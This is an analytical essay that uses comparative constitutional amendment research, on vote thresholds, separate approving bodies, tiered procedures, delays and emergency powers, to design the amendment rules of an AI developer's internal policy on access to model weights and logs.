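The Equal Rights Amendment, which would have guaranteed equal rights regardless of sex, won the votes it needed in Congress, but only 35 of the required 38 states ratified it in time. If the threshold had been 62% of states, 31 would have been enough.

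The direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact percentages. The model assumes that each voter's preferences are drawn independently and that the spread of preferences stays constant. But members of Congress vote largely by party, so the 435 members of the House may behave like a much smaller body. Dixon and Holden concede that legislators might also have voted differently if the threshold had been lower, since it is easy to support a popular amendment that will fail anyway. However, the coin-toss example doesn't depend on the assumptions about 1789, and they later found fewer amendments in US states with larger legislative houses.

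They point out that companies face the same problem when the number of shareholders grows. An access committee would face it too if it added members. Suppose the committee expands from five members to ten and keeps its four-fifths threshold, so that a change needs eight votes instead of four. A good change that each member backs with probability 0.8 then passes 68% of the time, down from 74%. If the developer lowers the threshold to seven votes, the good change passes 88% of the time, and a harmful change that each member backs with probability 0.3 passes 1.1% of the time. Both figures are better than those for four votes out of five. This works only if the five new members decide for themselves rather than take instructions from the chief executive.

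Dixon and Holden suggest a sliding scale, in which the required share falls automatically as the body grows. They warn that this is dangerous if a single party dominates the body, because that party could then pass amendments alone. An access policy should at least specify whether the threshold is a number of votes or a share, and whether a share is of all members or only of those present. If the rule requires four votes and the committee grows to nine, less than half the committee can approve a change, so whoever can add seats can weaken the rule. Requiring four fifths of those present is worse, because the chief executive can call the meeting for a week when the doubters are away.

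### The objection from majority rule

Requiring four votes out of five allows two people to defeat three. The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg argues in *Counting the Many* that this is usually wrong. One of her examples is British Columbia's 2005 referendum on a new electoral system, which a citizens' assembly had spent most of a year designing. The proposal won 57.7% of the vote and a majority in 77 of the 79 electoral districts, but it failed because the government had set a threshold of 60%.

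Defenders of supermajority rules say the rules keep institutions stable, encourage consensus and protect vulnerable minorities. Schwartzberg replies that a threshold is too blunt for these purposes because it gives a veto to any minority that is large enough, and that minority may be powerful rather than vulnerable. US senators used the filibuster, which lets a minority prevent a vote, against civil rights laws. *When Should the Majority Rule?*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, similarly distinguishes the US Bill of Rights, which protects individual rights, from the filibuster, which protects the interests of legislative minorities but arguably not their rights.

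Schwartzberg also argues that supermajority rules conflict with equality. A group that counts votes has accepted that each member's judgment is worth counting, and in a democracy it should presume that these judgments have equal merit. A supermajority rule gives extra weight to the judgments of people who prefer the status quo. As historical support, she points out that medieval papal electors relaxed their unanimity requirement to a supermajority because they had accepted that some voters would err. People began using supermajorities to restrain majorities only later.

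The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule connects this argument to May's theorem in *The Filibuster Does Not Protect Minority Interests*, a favourable review of the book in The New Republic. Under this theorem, when a group chooses between two options, simple majority rule is the only method that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, gives a decision, and responds to changes in votes in the right direction. A supermajority rule treats voters alike but favours the status quo.

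Vermeule also reports an objection by Anthony McGann, the most awkward one for people who want to protect minorities. A minority harmed by an existing rule needs allies to overturn it, and a higher threshold means it needs more of them. If the access policy bars safety researchers from inspecting the strongest model and two committee members want to lift the ban, they need one ally when the threshold is three votes and two when it is four.

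The replies mostly accept that supermajority rules favour the status quo, but deny that this settles whether the rules are justified. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* argues that May's theorem shows only that the bias needs a justification, and that there often is one. For example, a person who tends to overeat may sensibly make it harder to decide to eat than to decide not to. Schwartzberg herself accepts the bias for juries, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, and for a limited set of rights.

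Schwartzberg's alternative, which she calls complex majoritarianism, lets simple majorities decide but uses procedures that make them reflect first. A legislature might have to pass an amendment twice, some time apart. The legal scholar Eric Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg’s Counting the Many*, replies that this is just another way of favouring the status quo. He adds that clubs, companies and nonprofits, which people join voluntarily, use supermajority rules almost everywhere. Both methods do favour the status quo, but a two-thirds rule favours it more, because a majority that stays together will eventually win two votes but may never reach two thirds. That is a good reason to prefer Schwartzberg's method in a democracy, but in a committee whose members the chief executive appoints, the main worry is a majority that stays together.

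The argument from equality is also much weaker inside a company. Committee members hold their seats to do a job, not to govern themselves as citizens, so requiring a fourth signature before exposing something the company can never get back doesn't insult the three who have already signed. Their position is closer to a jury's, because one kind of error is much worse than the other.

McGann's objection applies here too. If every change to rule B needs four votes, a chief executive with two loyal members can block a stricter rule, whereas blocking it under a simple majority would take three. The developer can avoid this by requiring four votes only for changes that weaken the rule, although somebody must then decide which changes those are. Vermeule suggests getting the same caution from checks and balances between institutions, so that no recorded minority defeats a majority within the same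 body. The figures for the separate body also support this approach, provided that the body really is separate.

### Independence among people with one employer

Most of the voters in a company's internal procedure work for the company. They have the same chief executive and often own shares in the company, so two committees of employees may act as a single veto player even if nobody orders them to. *The Federalist* addressed the similar problem of keeping judges and presidents independent of the legislature, and its remedies apply fairly directly to companies.

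The people who appoint the second body should not depend on the people who appoint the first. If the chief executive appoints the access committee, the board's independent directors might appoint the security panel, or an outside organisation might fill some of its seats. Having a different executive appoint the panel isn't enough if that executive reports to the chief executive.

How panel members can be removed probably matters more for their independence than who appoints them. *Federalist 51* accepts that judges may owe their seats to another branch, because permanent tenure "must soon destroy all sense of dependence" on whoever appointed them. Few companies would appoint a panel for life, but a single fixed term, with removal only for misconduct and only by someone other than the chief executive, would achieve much of the same effect. Protecting the seat does little, however, for an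 employee on the panel whose manager can still fire them or move them to a dull project.

The same essay says that if judges or the executive depended on the legislature for their pay, their independence in every other respect "would be merely nominal". At a developer, pay includes bonuses and shares as well as salary. Someone with a large shareholding has a reason to approve whatever speeds up the next release, even without being threatened. Outside members have the same conflict if the company pays them in shares, or if the chief executive decides whether to renew their fee. A fixed cash payment that the board sets in advance would avoid both problems.

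Making the second body different also has a drawback, because people who distrust the company altogether will block good changes along with harmful ones. If each panel member supported good changes only half the time, a good change would pass 47% of the time with a threshold of three committee votes, down from 84%. The panel should therefore consist of people who understand the systems and want the company to succeed, but who don't owe their position to the person they may have to refuse.

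Independent information is the easiest of these conditions to overlook. All the calculations above assume that the voters judge separately. Suppose instead that all eight people on the two bodies rely on one briefing from the chief executive's office, and that it convinces either all of them or none. Each person still backs a harmful change with probability 0.3, but the change now passes 30% of the time under every rule in the table, including unanimity, so neither a higher threshold nor a second body reduces the risk. The panel therefore needs its own access to the logs that rule A requires, and at least one person who can interpret them and does not report to the chief executive.

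## Do harder amendment rules lead to less change?

If the voters' opinions stay the same, raising the threshold or requiring a second body's approval can only make change rarer. But countries with stricter amendment rules may also differ in many other ways, including how willing their politicians are to amend anything. Political scientists have therefore compared the rules with amendment rates, and one influential study found that the rules made no detectable difference.

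### A study of 790 constitutions

Testing the effect of amendment rules requires measuring how strict they are, and researchers disagree about how to do this. As Richard Albert notes in *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, Donald Lutz ranked the US Constitution the hardest of 32 to amend, while Astrid Lorenz ranked Belgium's the hardest of 39. Arend Lijphart placed Germany and Japan at the top, tied with the United States.

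Ginsburg and Melton (2015), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, compared several such indexes and found that most correlated only weakly with one another. They then examined 790 past and present constitutions from both democracies and dictatorships. For each, they recorded the vote threshold, how many bodies could propose or had to approve an amendment, whether the legislature had to vote in more than one session, and other features such as the constitution's length and age. None of the institutional variables had a statistically significant effect on how often countries amended their constitutions. Some of the relationships ran opposite to what would be expected, with higher thresholds associated with more amendments.

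"Amendment culture" did predict the amendment rate. Ginsburg and Melton define it as a set of shared attitudes about how desirable it is to amend. Two countries with identical rules might behave differently because people in one treat the constitution as sacred, while people in the other expect to update it regularly. No survey data on these attitudes existed, so Ginsburg and Melton used the rate at which each country had amended its previous constitution as a proxy. A country on its first constitution scored zero.

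The result persuaded many researchers that the written procedure was a poor guide to a constitution's flexibility. Some proposed measuring flexibility by how often people amend the constitution, but that measure couldn't be used to test whether flexible rules lead to more amendments.

### Is the measure of culture circular?

The measure can count the effect of an amendment rule as an effect of culture. The United States scores as having a culture of never amending because its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, was never amended. But the Articles gave every state a veto, which is why no amendment passed.

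*Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments*, a chapter of a 2025 book by Tsebelis, generalizes the objection. Tsebelis compared the present constitutions of democratic countries with their previous ones and found that most were as hard to amend as the ones they replaced. The same was true of a smaller majority of the countries that had moved from dictatorship to democracy. If a country keeps its amendment rule when it replaces its constitution, a steady amendment rate may result from the unchanged rule.

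There is also a statistical problem. When researchers use a past value of something to predict its present value, the past value tends to absorb the influence of everything else that persists. Tsebelis demonstrated this with invented data in which he had set the true effects himself, and then ran the same kind of regression as Ginsburg and Melton:

| Variable | True effect | Estimate from 100 cases |
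|---|---|---|
| First institutional rule | 0.1 | −0.58 |
| Second institutional rule | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Third institutional rule | 0.3 | −0.01 |
| Previous amendment rate | 0.8 | 0.98 |

The second rule had as large an effect as the previous amendment rate, but the regression barely detected it. So Ginsburg and Melton's method can hide real effects, though this doesn't show that it did so in their data. Amendment rules tend to persist from one constitution to the next, but if amendment habits persist too, the data cannot separate their effects. A country may also keep an easy rule because its politicians like amending.

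Contiades and Fotiadou (2016), in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, believe that culture matters a great deal but doubt that anyone can measure it, especially by counting amendments. They point out that the number of amendments and people's attitudes to amending influence each other. They also question whether the same measure can suit both democracies and dictatorships, since a dictator may ignore the constitution's text.

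### An index for 94 democracies

Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, limited the comparison to 94 democracies and measured their amendment rules differently from earlier indexes, most of which counted either the size of the required majority or the number of bodies that must approve. Constitutions that require fewer bodies to approve an amendment tend to require larger majorities. Among countries that require only one body's approval, 89% demand at least two thirds of its votes, compared with 52% of countries that require the approval of three bodies. An index that counts only one of these requirements will therefore rate some strict constitutions as lax.

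Tsebelis's index adds up the approval thresholds of all the elected bodies that must agree. Greece requires approval by three fifths of one parliament and, after an election, half of the next, so it scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. A second chamber adds to the score only to the extent that its party composition differs from the first's. Germany requires two thirds of each chamber, but their party compositions are fairly similar, so it scores about 0.86 instead of 1.33. That is close to the average of 0.88, although Lijphart had put Germany in the top group. Minor hurdles, such as a delay between votes, add 0.01.

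On this measure, countries with stricter rules have fewer amendments. An increase of one standard deviation in rigidity is associated with a fall of about a third of a standard deviation in the amendment rate, and Tsebelis estimates that adding a referendum requirement roughly halves the rate. The result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the rules alone account for only about 11% of the variation between countries.

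Tsebelis expected only a loose relationship between how strict a country's amendment rules are and how often it amends its constitution. Strict rules keep the amendment rate low whatever people want, whereas lax rules merely permit amendments. One country with lax rules may amend its constitution every year, while people in another may be content with theirs. Rates should therefore vary widely among countries with lax rules and cluster near zero among countries with strict ones. Ordinary regression assumes that the spread is the same however strict the rules are, so Tsebelis used a version that estimates changes in both the average and the spread. He found that both fell as the rules got stricter.

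Tsebelis also expected the rules to matter more for important amendments. A technical correction may face no objections, so it can pass under almost any procedure, while people who want a major change will calculate whether they have the votes before they try. He asked experts on each country to sort its amendments into three classes of importance. His model explained more when he left out the least important class, and most of the improvement was in how well it explained the spread.

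This is better evidence than the null result, because the index covers both devices and leaves out states where the text may not constrain anyone. But the importance ratings for some countries come from a single expert. The index also uses only the first amendment procedure listed in each constitution, so it omits the special procedures for the most strongly protected articles. And a high score does not guarantee that a hurdle works as intended. Contiades and Fotiadou report that constitutional amendments normally play no part in Greek elections, so the election between the two votes lengthens the procedure without giving voters much of a say.

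The index gives the example policy 0.6 if a change needs three votes out of five and 1.0 if it needs unanimity. Requiring three votes out of five plus two out of three in a separate body scores 1.27, the strictest of the three. By the probabilities used earlier, however, this two-body rule is stricter than unanimity only if the chief executive controls at least four of the five committee members. A sum of thresholds is good enough for comparing 94 countries, but a developer should work out who would actually have to agree.

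### Measuring attitudes more directly

Tarabar and Young (2020), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, replaced the previous amendment rate with the Hofstede indexes, which score national cultures from surveys. They studied up to 128 periods under a constitution in 54 countries. Amendments were more frequent in countries that scored as more individualistic and as more comfortable with uncertainty. Once they controlled for these scores, the previous amendment rate no longer reliably predicted the present one.

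However, the original surveys covered employees of IBM's foreign subsidiaries in the 1960s and 1970s, who may not have resembled their countries' politicians. Tsebelis also doubts that individualism could affect amendments without affecting simpler things first. He expected individualistic countries to have lower income taxes, but found that they had higher ones among 28 democracies.

India and Spain are about equally easy to amend on Tsebelis's index, yet India has amended its constitution more than ten times as often. Tsebelis's *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments* discusses a 2023 article in the *American Political Science Review* in which Blake and colleagues explain such differences by social capital, meaning trust and participation in civic life. An amendment requires people to organise, bargain and believe one another's promises, and trust makes all of this easier. In 57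 democracies, they found more amendments where people trusted political institutions more and where activism (signing petitions or joining protests) was more common. Stricter rules still went with fewer amendments. When Tsebelis reanalysed the same countries, activism was the only one of these social capital measures with a significant effect, and only if he included trivial amendments.

Blake and colleagues also followed 80 democracies over time. In all but two, amendments became more likely as civic participation rose. Tsebelis considers this approach more productive, because it compares each country with itself under largely unchanged rules.

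Their data on American states separate proposal from ratification. Requiring a two-thirds vote in the legislature instead of a simple majority made no reliable difference to how many amendments it proposed, but differences in referendum rules affected how many the voters ratified. This is one study of places that amend often, but it fits the earlier argument for a separate body.

### The same text in different periods

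Albert objects that nobody can tell from a constitution's text how hard it is to amend. The US constitution has always required the same majorities for amendment, but the pace of amendment has varied. Americans have proposed roughly 12,000 amendments and ratified 27, with fifteen in the first third of the constitution's life, seven in the second and five in the last. In the Progressive Era, a period of reform from the 1890s through the 1910s, four amendments passed in less than a decade, and some members of Congress wanted to make the procedure harder. Albert now calls the constitution "constructively" unamendable, which means that people can amend it in theory but not in practice.

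The country already had 48 states when it ratified the four Progressive Era amendments, so growth in the number of states, which Dixon and Holden blame for part of the difficulty, cannot explain much of the change since then. Albert puts more weight on party division and reverence for the Constitution. Politicians have also become used to seeking change through courts and ordinary laws. Jackson (2015), in *The (Myth of Un)amendability of the US Constitution*, argues that people overstate the difficulty of the formal procedure and that some oppose amendment on principle. Reformers who believe an amendment is hopeless don't attempt one, and the resulting lack of amendments seems to confirm their belief.

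Tsebelis replies that unwritten factors make amendment easier in some countries and harder in others, so they should cancel out in a large sample. He simulated data in which these factors varied much more than the written rules did, and set the true effect of the written rules at −0.6. His estimate of that effect was −0.62 with 100 countries but −1.55 with ten.

The reply works only if the unwritten factors are unrelated to the written rules. If politicians who distrust one another write strict procedures and then refuse to cooperate, a larger sample won't separate the two causes. The reply also helps only people who want to know about countries in general. In the same simulations, one country had a written difficulty of 5.4 and an actual difficulty of 3.9. A developer has only one access policy, so Albert is right that the text is not enough for a developer's purposes.

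### Do strict rules lead to replacement?

People who cannot amend a constitution may replace it. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, found that constitutions that were easier to amend were generally less likely to be replaced, although the risk rose again for extremely flexible ones. Albert, interviewed in The Sun's *Made to Be Broken*, cites their average lifespans for constitutions of 19 years worldwide and 43 years in democracies.

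That suggests a moderate level of difficulty, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. Tsebelis points out that the study measured flexibility by how often a constitution was amended, not by its amendment rules. The sample also included dictatorships, and the risk began to rise in the middle of the range, not at the extreme. His own data cannot settle the question because they cover only constitutions still in force in 2013. Of those more than a century old, he counts six with low rigidity scores and three with high ones. This gives little support to flexibility, because the cut-off for "low" is just above the average for all 94 countries.

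In the example, replacing the access policy could be a way around its amendment rule. Rule E, which protects rule B, requires five votes to change certain rules, but a chief executive who cannot get five might ask the committee to adopt an entirely new policy with three votes. The developer should specify that adopting a new policy counts as changing every protected rule that the new policy omits or weakens. This would make replacement harder but wouldn't remove the pressure for it, so the developer should protect only a few rules that it is confident it will still want in several years.

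### What a developer can infer

Tsebelis leaves out undemocratic states because their rulers may ignore the constitution. A chief executive who appoints the committee and can dismiss the administrators may likewise ignore a developer's amendment rules. The evidence that amendment rules work therefore applies to a developer only if somebody can make the chief executive follow them. Otherwise, a five-vote threshold may have as little effect as the thresholds in Ginsburg and Melton's sample.

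Even when everyone follows the procedure, a habit of approving changes can matter more than the threshold. Suppose again that each of five independent members backs a harmful change with probability 0.3. If the change needs three votes, it passes 16.3% of the time. The developer then raises the threshold to four votes, but over the years members get used to saying yes, and the probability that each backs the change rises to 0.5. The change now passes 18.8% of the time, despite the higher threshold.

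The developer should therefore record what the committee does as well as what its rules require. A useful record would include each request to weaken a protected rule, who made it, how long the members took and what reasons they gave. The approval rate alone can mislead, because a committee that approves everything may be a rubber stamp, or staff may bring it only the changes they expect to pass, as politicians do with major amendments. To distinguish these cases, the record must include proposals that people withdrew after an informal conversation. An outside reviewer could also ask how the committee handled the few requests that the chief executive badly wanted.

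None of these studies assigned amendment rules at random, and a comparison between developers would have the same limitation. A cautious company may choose a high threshold and also rarely want to loosen its rules, so researchers could mistake the effect of its caution for an effect of the threshold. A company could instead compare its own decisions before and after it raised the threshold. But companies often tighten their rules after a scare, and a scare also makes committee members more careful, at least for a while.

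## Different procedures for different rules, delays and emergencies

The staff list in rule C has to stay easy to update, while the two-person check in rule B needs strong protection, so no single threshold suits both. Many constitutions avoid this problem by having several amendment procedures, which *Tiered Constitutional Design* (Dixon and Landau, 2018) calls tiering.

### Why constitutions have tiers

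A long constitution contains different kinds of provisions. A formula for sharing tax revenue between levels of government may need correcting within a few years. A limit on presidential terms rarely needs correcting, but an aspiring autocrat will want to remove it. Dixon and Landau argue that a moderate amendment threshold for the whole text suits neither provision. They would make most of the constitution fairly easy to change and lock only the "democratic minimum core", meaning whatever competitive elections depend on, such as independent courts and a free press.

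Richard Albert has treated tiers mainly as a way for a country to express its most basic values. Dixon and Landau accept that tiers can do this, but also want them to constrain people who try to change the constitution. They have reason to keep the top tier short, because each provision added to it makes the constitution more rigid. They favour few tiers, such as two plus a procedure for replacing the whole constitution.

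An amendment procedure also has to suit the threat it guards against. In California, citizens can put a constitutional "amendment" on the ballot by petition, but a more fundamental "revision" must first win a two-thirds vote in the legislature. The state's Supreme Court has mostly treated only changes to the structure of government as revisions. Voters therefore cannot use a petition to make sweeping changes to institutions whose incumbents may be blocking reform. Yet in 2009 the court upheld a petition-based amendment that ended same-sex marriage in the state. Dixon and Landau think this makes little sense, since petitions are most useful against self-interested politicians and most dangerous to unpopular minorities.

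### South Africa and Canada

The South African Government's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (1996) has three tiers, and the Government of Canada's *The Constitution Acts 1867 to 1982* contain five procedures:

| Country | What changes | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | The founding values, and the subsection that protects them | 75% of the National Assembly and six of the nine provinces |
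| South Africa | The Bill of Rights | Two thirds of the Assembly and six provinces |
| South Africa | Anything else | Two thirds of the Assembly, plus six provinces if the change affects provincial matters |
| Canada | The monarchy, the Supreme Court's composition, the amendment procedures and a few other matters | Both houses of Parliament and all ten provinces |
| Canada | Most other matters | Both houses, and two thirds of the provinces with at least half the population |
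| Canada | Provisions that apply only to some provinces | Both houses and the provinces concerned |
| Canada | The federal executive and Parliament, with exceptions | Parliament alone |
| Canada | A province's own constitution, with exceptions | That province's legislature alone |

South Africa's National Assembly has 400 seats, so changing the constitution's founding values takes 300 votes and changing any other part takes 267. In 2004 the African National Congress won 279 seats, enough in the Assembly to change any part except the founding values, for which it was 21 votes short.

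The top tier's double entrenchment doesn't cover the rest of section 74, which sets out the amendment procedures. Anyone proposing an amendment must publish it for comment at least 30 days before introducing it, and the Assembly must then wait another 30 days before voting. Changing the subsections that impose these waits appears to require only two thirds of the Assembly, perhaps with the provinces' support. A party with 267 seats might therefore abolish the waits, though they would apply to the amendment abolishing them. It would still need 300 votes to change the founding values, but it could then hold that vote without notice. Canada prevents this by requiring unanimity for any change to the part of its constitution that contains the amendment procedures.

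Canada's general procedure also has a minimum and a maximum duration. An amendment cannot take effect within a year of the first resolution unless every province has already voted for or against it. After three years the proposal lapses, so no one can rely on very old approvals. The Meech Lake Accord, a package of amendments intended to win Quebec's acceptance of the constitution, failed in June 1990 because two provinces had not approved it within the three years. Parts of the package needed unanimity, so in practice all of it did. Bundling a routine change with a protected one subjects both to the harder requirement.

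### When a delay changes who decides

South Africa's 30-day waits give the same legislators time to reconsider, whereas Sweden leaves the second decision to a newly elected parliament. Under *The Instrument of Government* (2024), Sweden's main constitutional law, parliament (the Riksdag) must pass an amendment twice in identical words, with a general election in between. The proposal must normally reach the chamber at least nine months before that election. According to the Riksdag's *Vilande grundlagsändringar* (2026), the purpose is to protect democracy and leave time for reflection.

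The votes can be less than six months apart. The Riksdag's *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026) gives the dates of the votes on one set of amendments as 20 May and 11 November 2026. Between the votes, though, voters had the chance to remove the members who supported the amendments. A minority can also put a pending amendment to voters directly. If a tenth of the members propose a referendum and a third vote for one, it takes place on election day. The amendment then fails if most participants reject it and the votes against exceed half the valid votes in the election.

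Each of the two votes has so far needed only a simple majority. The Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende* (2026) describes a stricter rule that takes effect on 1 April 2027. The first vote will then need at least half of all members, and the second at least two thirds, or 233 of 349. *Sweden Locks In Democratic Safeguards* (Teige, 2026) reports that the final vote on this change was 284 to 61. The Riksdag adopted the stricter rule under the looser one, as the access committee would if it used three votes to adopt a rule requiring four. The final vote would also have met the new threshold, which makes it harder for a later majority to dismiss the rule as imposed by a narrow majority.

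Finland has a similar procedure with a way to skip the election. Under section 73 of its constitution, parliament first approves an amendment by a simple majority and leaves it pending until after the next election, when the new parliament must adopt it by two thirds of the votes cast. But if five sixths of those voting declare the amendment urgent, the sitting parliament can adopt it immediately by two thirds. When all 200 members vote, any 34 can block the declaration of urgency. Parliament used the urgent route in 2018 for an amendment that allowed wider surveillance of communications for national security.

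Sweden also has a five-sixths rule, but it permits much less. Five sixths of the Riksdag's constitution committee can waive the nine months' notice, and nobody can waive the election.

The social theorist Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) explored the comparison between such rules and Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. On this view, a delay protects people from what they would do in fear, anger or enthusiasm and later regret. By *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster had come to doubt the comparison. Ulysses bound himself, whereas the people who write constitutions often want to bind others, such as their opponents or later generations. They also tend to write during crises, when their own passions are strong. Finally, Ulysses had a crew to keep him bound, but a whole society has no one outside it to enforce its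 rules.

The first of these doubts matters most for a developer, because a delay is much less effective against a settled interest than against a passion. Suppose a scare makes each of five independent committee members 70% likely to support repealing rule B, and a month later that falls back to 30%. If repeal takes three votes, it passes 84% of the time during the scare. If it has to pass again a month later, it passes both votes only 14% of the time. But if the chief executive wants the repeal and controls three members, it passes both votes every time.

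Changing the members can help even then. If an outside body replaced two of the three loyal members with independent ones between the votes, the second vote would succeed only 35% of the time. But under rule D the chief executive fills the seats, and could use a long wait to replace the doubters. Sweden's delay protects the constitution because the voters, not the government, choose the new chamber.

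### Emergency powers

Constitutions often grant temporary powers for emergencies such as floods or cyberattacks, when a government may be unable to wait for the normal procedure. The Riksdag's *Stärkt konstitutionell beredskap* (2026) describes new powers that Sweden has just created for serious peacetime crises. From 1 January 2027, parliament will be able to grant the government special rule-making powers by a qualified majority and withdraw them at any time.

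Brandt (2026), in the critical account *The severe attacks on the Swedish constitution the last week*, adds that the qualified majority is three quarters of those voting. The government can also activate the powers itself when it clearly cannot wait for parliament. In particularly urgent cases, it can then issue rules that would normally require legislation, including some restrictions on rights. These rules last at most three months, and the government must submit them to parliament within a week.

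The amendment passed by 322 votes to 21. The dispute was over how soon lawmakers should have a say, according to *Who Holds Power in a Swedish Crisis?* (Teige, 2026). *Ja till ändring av grundlagen* (Johansson, 2026) reports the wider criticism that a future government could abuse the powers.

An expiry date means that the government has to find a majority to keep emergency rules in force, rather than opponents having to find one to repeal them. Under section 37 of South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for at most three months at a time. The required vote rises from a majority of the members for the first extension to 60% for any later one.

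The same section lists rights that cannot be suspended even in an emergency, including the rights to life and human dignity, and lets courts decide whether a declaration of emergency was valid. A government with a majority may be able to prolong an emergency, but it cannot lawfully suspend those rights.

Some constitutions also forbid amendments during an emergency, to prevent anyone from using a temporary crisis to make a permanent change. Article 60 of Brazil's constitution does this, and it also forbids amendments while the federal government has taken over some of a state's functions. In February 2018 President Temer put a general in charge of public security in the state of Rio de Janeiro, which blocked a pension amendment that his own government wanted. He said he would suspend the intervention for the vote, but the government soon gave up on the amendment, which probably lacked enough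 support anyway. A ban of this kind is weak if the person it restrains can suspend the emergency for a vote and then resume it.

### Two tiers and a fast route for the example policy

Two tiers are enough for the example policy. Rule C goes in the lower tier, where three committee votes can change a rule without a waiting period. Rules A, B, D and E go in the upper tier, along with the rules on who appoints the committee and how long it must wait. South Africa's waiting periods are easier to amend than the founding values they help to protect. The developer can avoid this by putting its waiting periods in the same tier as the rules they protect.

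For the upper tier, rule E could require the votes of four of the five committee members and two of the three members of a separate panel. Both bodies would have to pass the same vote again at least 30 days later. This would replace the unanimity requirement, which lets one member block any correction. A company cannot hold a general election between the votes to bring in different decision-makers, so the panel has to provide them, and the board's independent directors should appoint it.

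Newly written rules may be faulty, and the upper tier would make the faults hard to correct. Dixon and Landau mention Albert's proposal to make some provisions unamendable for a fixed period and then move them to a higher tier where change is possible but difficult. A developer that is unsure of a rule could do the opposite, keeping it in the lower tier for a six-month trial and then moving it up automatically. Anyone who wanted to keep the rule easy to change would have to win a vote before the trial ended.

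Security staff cannot wait 30 days while someone is copying the weights. They should be able to suspend a suspicious account immediately, since that only applies the existing policy. Sometimes, however, they will need a new restriction for everybody, for example to close an interface that an attacker has learned to exploit. Two senior security staff could have the power to impose one together, under these conditions:

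- They tell the committee and the panel within 24 hours and give their reasons.
- The restriction ends after 72 hours unless two of the three panel members ratify it.
- A ratified restriction lasts for at most 30 days, and extending it again takes all three panel members.
- They cannot impose it again for the same incident without the panel's consent.
- Nobody can change an upper-tier rule while it is in force.

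The last condition resembles Brazil's ban and has the same weakness, because two security staff could delay an amendment they disliked by declaring an emergency. The short time limit and the bar on repetition keep that power small.

At expiry, the system should automatically restore the earlier setting unless it has received the panel's approvals. If the panel fails to meet, this could reopen the interface to the attacker. Each panel member therefore needs a deputy, and the system should warn members and deputies well before the deadline.

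This route can only restrict access. An expiry date makes the effects of a power temporary only if people can undo them. Sweden's emergency rules stop applying after three months, and much of ordinary life can then resume. But a copy of the weights made while rule B was suspended would still exist after the suspension ended, so rules A and B should be among the rules that no emergency can suspend.

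Engineers may still need the weights urgently at night, when one of the usual approvers is asleep. Developers should keep a list of reserve approvers, so that two people still have to agree. Sweden's War Delegation, a smaller group of members, can act in place of the full Riksdag in wartime. Under the new amendments, a member who becomes a government minister can no longer belong to it. Similarly, neither the person requesting access nor anyone who reports to them should ever be able to serve as the reserve approver.

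### Should tightening access be easier than loosening it?

The fast route is based on the assumption that restricting access is usually safe enough to do quickly. The company could extend this to every access rule, so that three votes could tighten a rule but loosening one would take the upper-tier procedure. A needless permission may lead to the loss of the company's weights, which is worse than losing a few weeks of work to a needless restriction. Two loyal committee members would also be unable to block a stricter version of rule B.

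Suppose rule C gives access to a research team that reports to the chief executive, the safety researchers, the security staff and some outside evaluators. Three committee members vote to remove the safety researchers because of the risk of theft. A month later they remove the evaluators, and then the security staff. Each vote tightens access and reduces the number of people who could steal the model. In the end, only the chief executive's research team can use it, which is the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worried about. Readmitting any of the other groups would count as loosening, so the rule meant to protect the policy would make this monopoly harder to undo.

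Rules A and B have the same problem. A requirement that both approvals come from the chief executive's office is stricter than rule B, because fewer pairs of people can satisfy it. Likewise, letting only that office read the logs tightens access to them.

Ecuador's experience suggests that this puzzle about wording can matter in practice. Dixon and Landau explain that two thirds of its legislature can pass an ordinary amendment, but a change that restricts constitutional rights needs a constituent assembly, a body convened to write or rewrite a constitution. In 2014 the Constitutional Court allowed President Correa's government to abolish presidential term limits by the easiest procedure, partly because this expanded voters' right to choose and politicians' right to seek re-election. When his successor, Lenín Moreno, wanted to restore the limits, there was a credible threat that the court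 would call this a restriction of rights and require a constituent assembly. Moreno used a manoeuvre that Dixon and Landau consider questionable to schedule a referendum before the court could rule, and voters restored the limits in 2018.

Correa controlled the court, so a better-drafted rule might not have stopped him. But the distinction between expanding and restricting rights gave the court a respectable argument for ruling in his favor. Treating "tightening" access as a separate category would give a chief executive a similar argument, since almost any change that shuts out a rival can be presented as a security measure.

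The developer should ask instead what is left after the change:

- Does the system still log every use of the model, including use by executives, and can someone who doesn't report to them read the log?
- Does access to the weights still need approval from two people who do not answer to each other or to the same manager?
- Can at least two groups that report to different people still use and inspect the strongest model?

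A change that turns any of these answers into "no" should go through the upper-tier procedure, whether it appears to tighten or loosen the rules. Other restrictions can stay easy to adopt. For example, three votes could still remove the outside evaluators, as long as the safety researchers kept their access and did not report to the chief executive's team. Most of rule C therefore stays in the lower tier, but the minimum of two independent groups moves to the upper tier.

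The fast route needs the same limit. Otherwise two security staff could lock out everyone except their own department for 72 hours. They should be able to close the model to everybody, including themselves and the executives, or to particular groups only as long as two independent groups keep access. A complete shutdown is expensive, but it gives no faction sole use of the model, so the developer could let it last longer than other emergency restrictions before the panel has to ratify it.

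Plural access does increase the risk of a leak. If each person with access had an independent 1% chance per year of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten people and 33% with forty. This is a good reason not to give access to everyone who might find it useful, but a much weaker reason not to have two groups, because two teams of five carry the same risk in this calculation as one team of ten. Most team members also wouldn't need to handle the weights directly.

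Deciding whether two groups are really independent takes judgement. Dixon and Landau compare precise rules, such as a ban on changing a particular article, with broad standards, such as a ban on altering the constitution's fundamental structure. A precise rule is easier for people to rally around but also easier to evade. They cite Kim Scheppele's study of Hungary, where the governing party could defend each of its constitutional changes by pointing to something similar in another democracy, even though together the changes made the party very hard to remove from power. Each of the three votes that emptied rule C's list would look equally harmless on its own. Dixon and Landau recommend using both approaches in many cases. The access policy could name the rules in the upper tier and also cover any series of changes that would have the same effect as weakening one of them.

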